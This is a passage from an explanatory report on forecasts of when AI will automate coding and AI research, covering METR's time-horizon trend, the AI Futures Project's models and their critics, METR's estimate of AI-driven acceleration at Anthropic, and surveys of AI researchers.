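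None of this is conclusive, and the last few mistakes may be much harder to catch than the earlier ones. METR found that an exponential curve fit data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in early data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

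The recent speed-up could also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January figures, attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Companies could increase this training very quickly because they started from a low base. A company that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold twice before it reaches the whole budget. After that, further growth depends on getting more computing power. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time went back to seven months in January 2027, the one-month horizon would arrive in March 2029 instead of April 2028, and the one-year horizon in April 2031.

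The same chart could show growth that is accelerating and will continue to, or a single change in training that made the line steeper once. A few years of data can't separate these explanations, and Lewis would add that calling growth "faster than exponential" assumes that human hours are the right scale. METR's November results showed no slowdown, which is mild evidence against a return to the slower pace in 2026 but little evidence about 2027.

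### The AI 2027 timeline model and its critics

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their scenario with a model that quantified these choices. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This milestone is stricter than AC because the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

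Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would speed up, 45% that it would stay exponential, and 10% that it would slow down. He estimated the required horizon on tasks like METR's at ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic estimated it at six weeks. Going from six weeks to ten years takes more than six doublings, or 28 months if the doubling time stays at 4.5 months.

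The model nevertheless gave both men a median of 2027. Doubling at a constant rate would not have reached Lifland's ten years until 2031. The model's date was earlier because it allowed for the possibility that growth would accelerate and assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.

Their second method projected when scores on a benchmark of AI research engineering would stop rising, then added the time AI would need to handle what the benchmark left out, such as large codebases and working without ready-made tests. For working without ready-made tests, Jurkovic's median estimate was 3 months, Lifland's was 6 months, and that of two professional forecasters from FutureSearch was 18 months. With this method, the professionals' median date for the superhuman coder was 2032, four years later than Lifland's.

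Lifland revised the model within a month in response to objections. His median from the time-horizon method moved from 2027 to 2029, and the date by which he was 90% confident moved from 2039 to 2052. His overall judgement had been 2030 even before the revision, which suggests that he didn't fully trust the model's output either.

GPT-5 provided a sharper test that August. In *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. A commenter, β-redex, pointed out that the accelerating line in an AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would make up the difference in time. Another, Aaron Staley, noted that scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench were about 75%, while the scenario required 85% by the end of the month.

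The commenters were right about that line, since METR's figure was still below four hours in May 2026. But the line was steeper than the model's median settings imply. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 3.1 hours around the end of May 2026, within weeks of METR's measurement. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it reaches that level about two months later. The model's median settings have therefore matched the data well so far, although the period is too short to show whether growth is accelerating.

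Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) responded to the broader complaint by grading their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario would progress from full coding automation to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of within 2027. Counting each prediction separately instead gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider a worse guide. They raised their preliminary estimate to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August.

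Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon paper, made a more technical criticism of the model that replaced this one in December 2025. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he counts 33 adjustable inputs in the newer model. One of them sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and changing it can move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubts that anyone can determine the right value, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

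Kwa's alternative has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI could already do between a quarter and half of AI research work in January 2026, and that the remainder shrinks as models improve but never reaches zero. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and calls the inputs "basically educated guesses". But he found it hard to get a date after 2036 unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it, so he objects mainly to the precision of the earlier forecast and much less to its general direction.

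### The April 2026 inputs

The AI Futures Project was still relying on METR's time horizon that spring, and Transformer quotes it calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In the project's April forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised trend, new models that had continued the fast trend, and their own further analysis of the data.

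Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was a judgement about how useful a model with a given horizon is in practice, and no measurement could have settled it. At 5.5 months per doubling, going from 3.1 hours to three working years would take 60 months. The faster rate cuts that to 44 months, and the lower requirement cuts it further to 37. The growth rate therefore mattered more, but his reaction to one model still shortened the forecast by about six months.

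Even 37 months from May 2026 is June 2029, about a year after Kokotajlo's new median for AC, mid-2028. Unlike the simple calculation, the project's model allows growth to accelerate. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 three months earlier. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and both moved their forecasts for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier.

The project also cited supporting evidence unrelated to METR. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies, whom the forecasters respect, also kept predicting even earlier dates than the project did. The forecasters gave this little weight because many other researchers disagree, but they noted that if nobody inside the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

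### Uplift and revenue

By August, Lifland and colleagues had adopted a view of the time horizon close to Kwa's. They added two other indicators because people disagreed too much about the shape of the time horizon's growth.

The first is coding uplift at AI companies, and they assume that its excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

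| Input changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 (upper figure from METR's trial) | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 (lower figure from METR's trial) | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at AC (the full model's median) | September 2028 |

The required level was the worst problem with time horizons, but it matters least with uplift. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months, whereas the difference between Lifland's and Jurkovic's required horizons moved it by 28 months. This is the main reason the forecasters prefer uplift. They also think uplift's growth is closer to a plain exponential, so the forecast depends less on guessing the shape of the curve.

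The weak point is now the estimate of present uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR's figures are old and probably too low, while the higher ones come from asking employees, who may overestimate their uplift as the developers in METR's first trial did. Answers in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's long-term trend. They argue that exaggeration can't explain the growth unless it got worse over the same period. That is reasonable, but when uplift is close to 1, the method is sensitive to small errors in the starting value. If the true starting value had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the excess would have grown sixfold, not twelvefold.

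The second new indicator is the leading AI developer's revenue. The forecasters relate revenue to Epoch's index of benchmark results, on which each 15-point gain has so far come with a tenfold increase in revenue, and guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. Revenue is easy to check and reflects what customers will pay for, including reliability. But it also depends on prices, marketing and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold a year, at which rate the next tenfold increase would take 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

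Kokotajlo got similar dates for AC from all three indicators, which struck him because he had chosen the inputs without working out the results. This agreement is encouraging, but less so than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the same few people supplied every guess. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs.

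Their final forecasts differed much more than the indicators did. The dates assume that development goes as fast as the technology allows.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

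Kokotajlo stayed close to the model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in it and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and reduced it to 60%. Their 90% dates are 40 years apart, although they used the same model and evidence. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier again because of new evidence that AI was speeding up research.

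### Which horizon equals a dependable worker

Switching to uplift helps with AC, because that milestone is about how much a company gains from AI. It helps much less with the office assistant from the first section. No study shows what horizon an AI would need to be a reliable employee, so an 80% horizon of a month may sound sufficient for that job without being so.

Extending a trend to a date is difficult partly because an hour on METR's tasks isn't equivalent to an hour of ordinary work. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real projects, measured by how long the best people take. Lifland estimated ten years for an extension of METR's own tasks. This 20-fold difference comes purely from converting one kind of hour into the other, and it adds 17 months to the wait if horizons double every four months.

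The choice of 80% has no deep justification either. Lifland and Jurkovic chose it because it seemed roughly right and, for practical reasons, because METR publishes it. A company might want an assistant that completes month-long projects 99% of the time. After the 80% horizon reached a month, this would take another 4.5 doublings under the half-life formula, or more than five under METR's logistic curve. Those doublings would add roughly a year and a half to two years at the fast rate, and more than two and a half years at the slow one.

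### From software to other work

The trend is also mostly about software. Other work may lag because reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America.

If other kinds of work follow the same trend from a lower starting point, they will reach the same horizon later. Horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, visual computer tasks would trail software by about two years. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, and if the horizon for visual tasks grows more slowly, the gap will widen every year.

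Even within AI research, the starting point depends on the task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents perform for its staff. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. These are all technical jobs at one company, and a single horizon for "AI research" would hide most of the difference between them.

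Naam argues that the trend itself is wrong for real work. He estimates OpenAI's internal 80% horizon at 16 minutes in October 2026. From there, it would reach one month in November 2029 if it doubled every four months, or in March 2032 if it doubled every seven. He also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's chart or AI 2027 would predict. If it doubled only once a year, it would not reach one month until early 2036.

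His evidence on the growth rate covers only four months at one company. The benchmark figure in his comparison also looks too high. He puts the best 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours on 1 September, more than eight times METR's own figure from May and about three times what its November results imply. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, so the success rate could stay flat if they assign harder tasks as the agents improve. Repeating a fixed sample of ordinary work with each new model would avoid this problem.

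## AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend to a date assumes that its causes will keep driving it at the same pace. That may not hold, because AI companies use AI for a growing share of their own research. If AI speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and can do more of the research, speeding it up further. This loop, often called recursive self-improvement (RSI), is the main reason the earliest forecasts now fall in 2027.

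### When the loop speeds up and when it dies out

Whether AI research keeps accelerating in this way depends on how much progress each doubling of its pace requires. Suppose AI already makes research twice as fast as before, so that a calendar year brings two "old years" of progress, and that another two old years of progress would double the pace again. That doubling takes a year, after which research runs at four times the old pace. If every later doubling also requires two old years of progress, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all of them together, including the first, take less than two years.

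But each doubling may need more progress than the last, because good ideas get harder to find and the parts of research that people still do may be the hardest to automate. If each needs three times as much as the last (2, 6 and then 18 old years), the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the loop slows down. If each needs twice as much, every doubling takes a year, which is the break-even point. Nobody knows which side of that point AI research is on. Forecasters call the runaway case a "software-only singularity" if better algorithms can sustain it without more or better chips.

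### Forecasts based on computing power

The best-known early forecast of this kind left out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. She started from the human brain, which does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of about 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning up to that age takes about 10²⁴ operations. That was close to the bottom of her range, because AI learns much less efficiently than people do. By 2022 the largest language models had used more computation than that in training and were still far from an adult's abilities. The computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations, was near the top of her range.

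She put most of her probability between those extremes. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much a developer would pay, and arrived at a median of 2050. The range spanned 17 powers of ten, so the date depended heavily on which part of it she found plausible.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modeled this feedback loop in 2023. In his model, AI trained with more computation can do more kinds of work, including work on algorithms and chips, which speeds up further improvements. He mainly wanted to estimate how long the transition would take, and his median was about three years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. Partly general AI falls somewhere in that range, so his estimate implies that it would not stay partly general for long.

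### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, from December 2025, takes a similar approach but concentrates on research inside a leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computing power, and better algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises 12-fold. In simplified form, the model repeats this cycle:

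1. It takes the company's human workforce and its computing power for training, for experiments and for running AI, with a guess about how each will grow.
2. Effective compute determines how well AI codes. The work of human and AI programmers together makes up the company's coding labour.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. The model places AI's taste on the range found among human researchers and raises it as effective compute grows.
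5. The resulting research improves the algorithms, with diminishing returns. Better algorithms raise effective compute, and the cycle starts again.

The forecasters give each uncertain input a range, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and count how often each milestone arrives by a given date. The model also estimates the speed of AI progress at any moment relative to its historical rate, which proved important in November.

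Much of the disagreement about the loop concerns step three. Programmers can write experiments faster, but the experiments still have to run on chips. The table shows two invented ways of combining labour (L) and computing power (C), with computing power fixed. The flexible version takes the geometric mean, √(L × C). The strict version takes the harmonic mean, 2/(1/L + 1/C), which stays close to the scarcer input.

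| Coding labour | Experiments, flexible version | Experiments, strict version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

Under the strict version, even perfect coding AI would only double the number of experiments. Better research taste can still speed up research, because a company that chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. The model therefore treats SAR, which requires taste, as a much bigger step than AC.

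### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Forecasters used to guess how much AI was already speeding up AI research, mostly from staff surveys and a few trials. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave them better evidence.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens for the analysis.

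The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

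The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and give forecasters a reason to use the lower estimate. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would be a reason to keep the higher estimate.

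METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

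Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A published graph supports the 1.9, but the 80% is a judgement, and Anthropic kept the reasons for it private. The later forecasts depend on both figures.

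METR's independent review corrected the emphasis of Anthropic's public risk report in August, which acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

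### What doubled progress implies about researchers

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is now at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally supply a share s of the growth, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. That is 2.5 times if the share is two-thirds and 3 times if it is a half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

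Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which is the flexible version in the table above. Under that assumption, doubling output with the same chips takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. So the labour of Anthropic's researchers must be worth 4 to 9 times what it was without AI.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the new pace. She suggests that after several months the uplift may need to be around 10, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passed outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

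The strict version of the compute limit is hard to reconcile with these numbers. It allows at most a doubling of experiments, however much labour AI supplies, but these numbers would require algorithms to improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. Either METR's estimate is too high, or AI is also helping to choose better experiments, or computing power limits research less than the strict version assumes. Milder limits are still possible, and they might matter only when progress is faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check the reassuring conclusion.

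### From METR's estimate to a speed-up of 1.7

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration came from AI, because its model predicts that quantity. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. METR's two figures give about the same result. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which gives 1.72 times the old rate.

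The table applies the same arithmetic to METR's other figures. The last column shows the results if AI's share were half METR's guess.

| Overall speed-up | AI's part at 80% | AI's part at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR would not be surprised) | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| 3 (METR would not be surprised) | 2.6 | 1.8 |

A speed-up of 1.7 was far above what the model had predicted. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a speed-up that large puts actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which they had judged too fast earlier in the year. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz.

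When an observation is this unlikely under a model, either the model or the observation is wrong. The forecasters mostly blamed the model, but they could not firmly establish what was wrong with it, which left them poorly placed to issue new dates. A lower reading of the evidence would need much less explanation, because the all-developer figure gives 1.32, close to what Greenblatt had expected.

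### New dates for automated research

Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of SAR in several ways. Most are simple extrapolations, and the last returns to the full model.

| Method | SAR arrives | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 | No further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Staff may exaggerate; no further speed-up |
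| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | No further speed-up |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much automation existed a year ago |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes a software-only singularity |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) | The runs kept are rare |

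For the last method, the forecasters ran the model with its existing inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right. But the few runs that fit need extreme inputs, which also determine what those runs predict after November. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's November tests, where models recycled existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be better.

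The filtered date moves later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May. A rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November multiplies the excess over 1 by 3.5. Most of the runs that matched only the November figure had grown even faster, so they reached SAR earlier.

The agreement on 2027 isn't six separate pieces of evidence, because most of the extrapolations rely on Anthropic's internal numbers or on METR's analysis of them. If Anthropic is unusual, or its index is misleading, nearly all of the dates are wrong in the same direction. The method based on self-reported uplift gives the latest date, even though those reports are probably too high.

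All the forecasters who wrote the update concluded that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Lifland's median for AC, the easier coding milestone, was January 2030. Within three months, he expected SAR, the harder milestone, more than two years before that date. He and his colleagues name METR's assessment as the largest single reason for the change.

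Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks it goes too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed development. He also asks why the forecasters reacted so strongly to one set of points on a graph, when Anthropic and OpenAI had both been describing rapid internal progress for months.

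Mowshowitz warns more generally that small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. In the example at the start of this section, if each doubling of the pace needs three years of progress at the old pace instead of two, the whole process takes up to three years instead of two, and no one could detect that difference in the present data. So his "under 50%" is easier to defend than a confident yes or no.

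### Whether AI caused the acceleration

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that a new training method, rather than AI doing research, caused the speedup. Progress on Epoch's public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. At first, only OpenAI's models improved faster. Progress in Anthropic's models also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. Since each company sped up only once, and by about the same factor, Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method later.

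The argument fits METR's finding that the acceleration shrinks to 1.4 when all developers are included. Epoch AI has also checked that its earlier results on acceleration don't depend on how it counts model releases, which matters because a company that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster. METR accepts that something other than AI helped in late 2025. Unlike nostalgebraist, it thinks AI explains most of why the faster pace has continued, but its reasons are redacted.

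Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to see what else would fit the data. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger class than its earlier Opus models, so a jump in scores when they appeared might come from size alone. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in the trend, but dprkay found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fit quite well. If AI caused 80% of that increase in the growth rate, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

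Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single step and that the trend had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models that METR added make that explanation untenable, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Some acceleration at Anthropic therefore seems well established. It is less certain that the pace has fully doubled or that AI is the main cause. The cause matters more to the loop, because an advance in training can happen once and stop, whereas a speed-up from AI should grow as the AI improves.

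### Clear tasks and optimistic staff

Even a true doubling would apply only to well-specified tasks, because those are what the index measures. AI researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on and whether a result is meaningful. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes*, a collection of its less formal research, that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Agents have improved since then, but an index of benchmarks cannot show how much the gap between good scores and useful work has closed.

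The other evidence on the loop comes from asking staff, whose estimates have risen quickly. Cotra cites informal reports of an uplift of about 12 from Anthropic's internal models, which she notes is surprisingly close to her own figure of 10. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about an earlier survey, mainly criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what it asked or how long people spent answering. METR (2026) also objected that a staff survey Anthropic used in its February risk report had a small sample, coarse options and poor framing, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

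Running Cotra's calculation backwards shows how much the surveys matter. Under the flexible version, an uplift of 4 doubles the rate at which algorithms improve and speeds up overall progress by 1.5 to 1.7 times. An uplift of 12 speeds it up by 2.2 to 2.6 times. Both speedups would be lower if the calculation included the extra effort that harder ideas require. METR's estimate of the overall pace could therefore hold even if staff exaggerate their uplift and 12 is several times too high.

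Another estimate is based on code volume rather than people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in July, in another of METR's *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift above 2 for individual researchers from coding agents alone. That is well below 10, but the estimate concerns older models, and code volume is a poor measure of output.

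### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

All of this evidence comes from one company. The nearest thing to a second case is the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI released in November. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code.

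*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If computing power had grown steadily and nothing else had changed, the decline should have slowed, because each tenfold increase in computing power normally reduces loss by less than the one before.

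The 7.1 and METR's 1.9 aren't comparable because they measure the speed of different things. Loss has no fixed relation to how much work a model can do, so a sevenfold change in its slope doesn't mean that AI is becoming useful seven times as fast.

The timing also suggests that the bend in the line came from human research. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a commenter points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before the bend. Greg Brockman had described the model released around that point, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas from its human researchers, and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so a new one could fit in the five or six months between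 Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

If gw is right, the line should flatten once the backlog is gone, whereas if AI is responsible, it should stay steep or get steeper. The next few models will help distinguish these explanations, although a large increase in computing power could keep the line steep for a while either way.

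Anthropic has since released its own curve, in which loss also falls over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learns to solve scientific problems, write software and act as an assistant. Loss can help predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it misses what reinforcement learning adds, and reinforcement learning produced much of the progress of recent years.

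Other measures of OpenAI's models don't show the same bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note from 5 December that offers a possible reason. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, so a model might predict text far better than its predecessor without a matching rise on capability indices. Until somebody tests this, the loss data only weakly support the idea that the loop has started at OpenAI too, and they contain no direct evidence that AI did the research.

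### From automated research to an office assistant

SAR is a narrow milestone, so the forecasts for broad AI depend on how quickly automated researchers would produce AI that can do most other work. Mowshowitz expects this to happen quickly, because whoever has an SAR can use it to build better AI. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A conditional probability connects the two milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 65% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. If TED-AI can't come without SAR, this forecaster thinks an SAR would have a 77% chance (0.50/0.65) of leading to TED-AI before the end of the same year. Someone who accepted that 77% but gave SAR only a 45% chance would put TED-AI at 35%. If they also lowered the 77% to 25%, they would put TED-AI at 11%. So a person can agree with the AI Futures Project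 about automated research and still expect broadly capable workers much later.

The gap may be short because many of the weaknesses in today's AI are general. Better long-term memory, learning on the job and noticing its own mistakes would help an AI office assistant as much as an AI programmer, and automated researchers might need to develop each ability only once for every occupation. But other abilities need information the company doesn't have, such as what a good result looks like in a particular trade. This could lengthen the gap, because getting that information can require calendar time and people's cooperation, and faster research doesn't speed up either.

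Visual computer work, for example, trails software by 21 to 27 months if time horizons double every four months. If automated researchers made all the work needed to close that gap three times faster, closing it would take 7 to 9 months. If they sped up only half of the work that much, and the other half consisted of collecting examples from real offices at the present pace, it would take 14 to 18 months.

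A company with automated researchers would also have to choose what they work on. Improving the next model's research ability would speed up research further, so a company in a close race might put most of its computing power there and postpone work on office tasks such as invoices and slides. But the office assistant's job does not require the judgement of the world's best AI scientists, so ordinary progress could produce a dependable assistant before anyone has an SAR. Partly general AI could therefore arrive before or after SAR. The date of SAR mainly affects how fast the remaining weaknesses would disappear afterward.

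## Surveys, expert panels and the record of past forecasts

Most of the forecasts that put automated AI research in 2027 come from a small group of people, many of whom work together. Surveys and panels collect the opinions of hundreds or thousands of others, few of whom have built a forecasting model. Most of these people expect AI to match humans in all areas much later than 2027, but their answers vary a lot with how the question is worded.

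### Fifty years of asking researchers

In 1973 Donald Michie surveyed British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Almost all thought human-level computers were more than twenty years away, according to Muehlhauser's 2016 review of the history of such forecasts for Open Philanthropy. About forty years later, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance.

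Muehlhauser noticed that the typical date in a large collection of published predictions had moved later by about a year every year, so human-level AI was always predicted to be 10 to 50 years away. He suspected that people tend to choose dates in that range when they have no idea when a technology will arrive, because earlier dates seem reckless when nobody can see how to build it and later ones seem overconfident. If he was right, those dates contained little information about AI.

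The largest series of surveys began in 2016. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines that outdo people at every task, was 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 given in the 2022 survey. The median had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The researchers in the 2023 round also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

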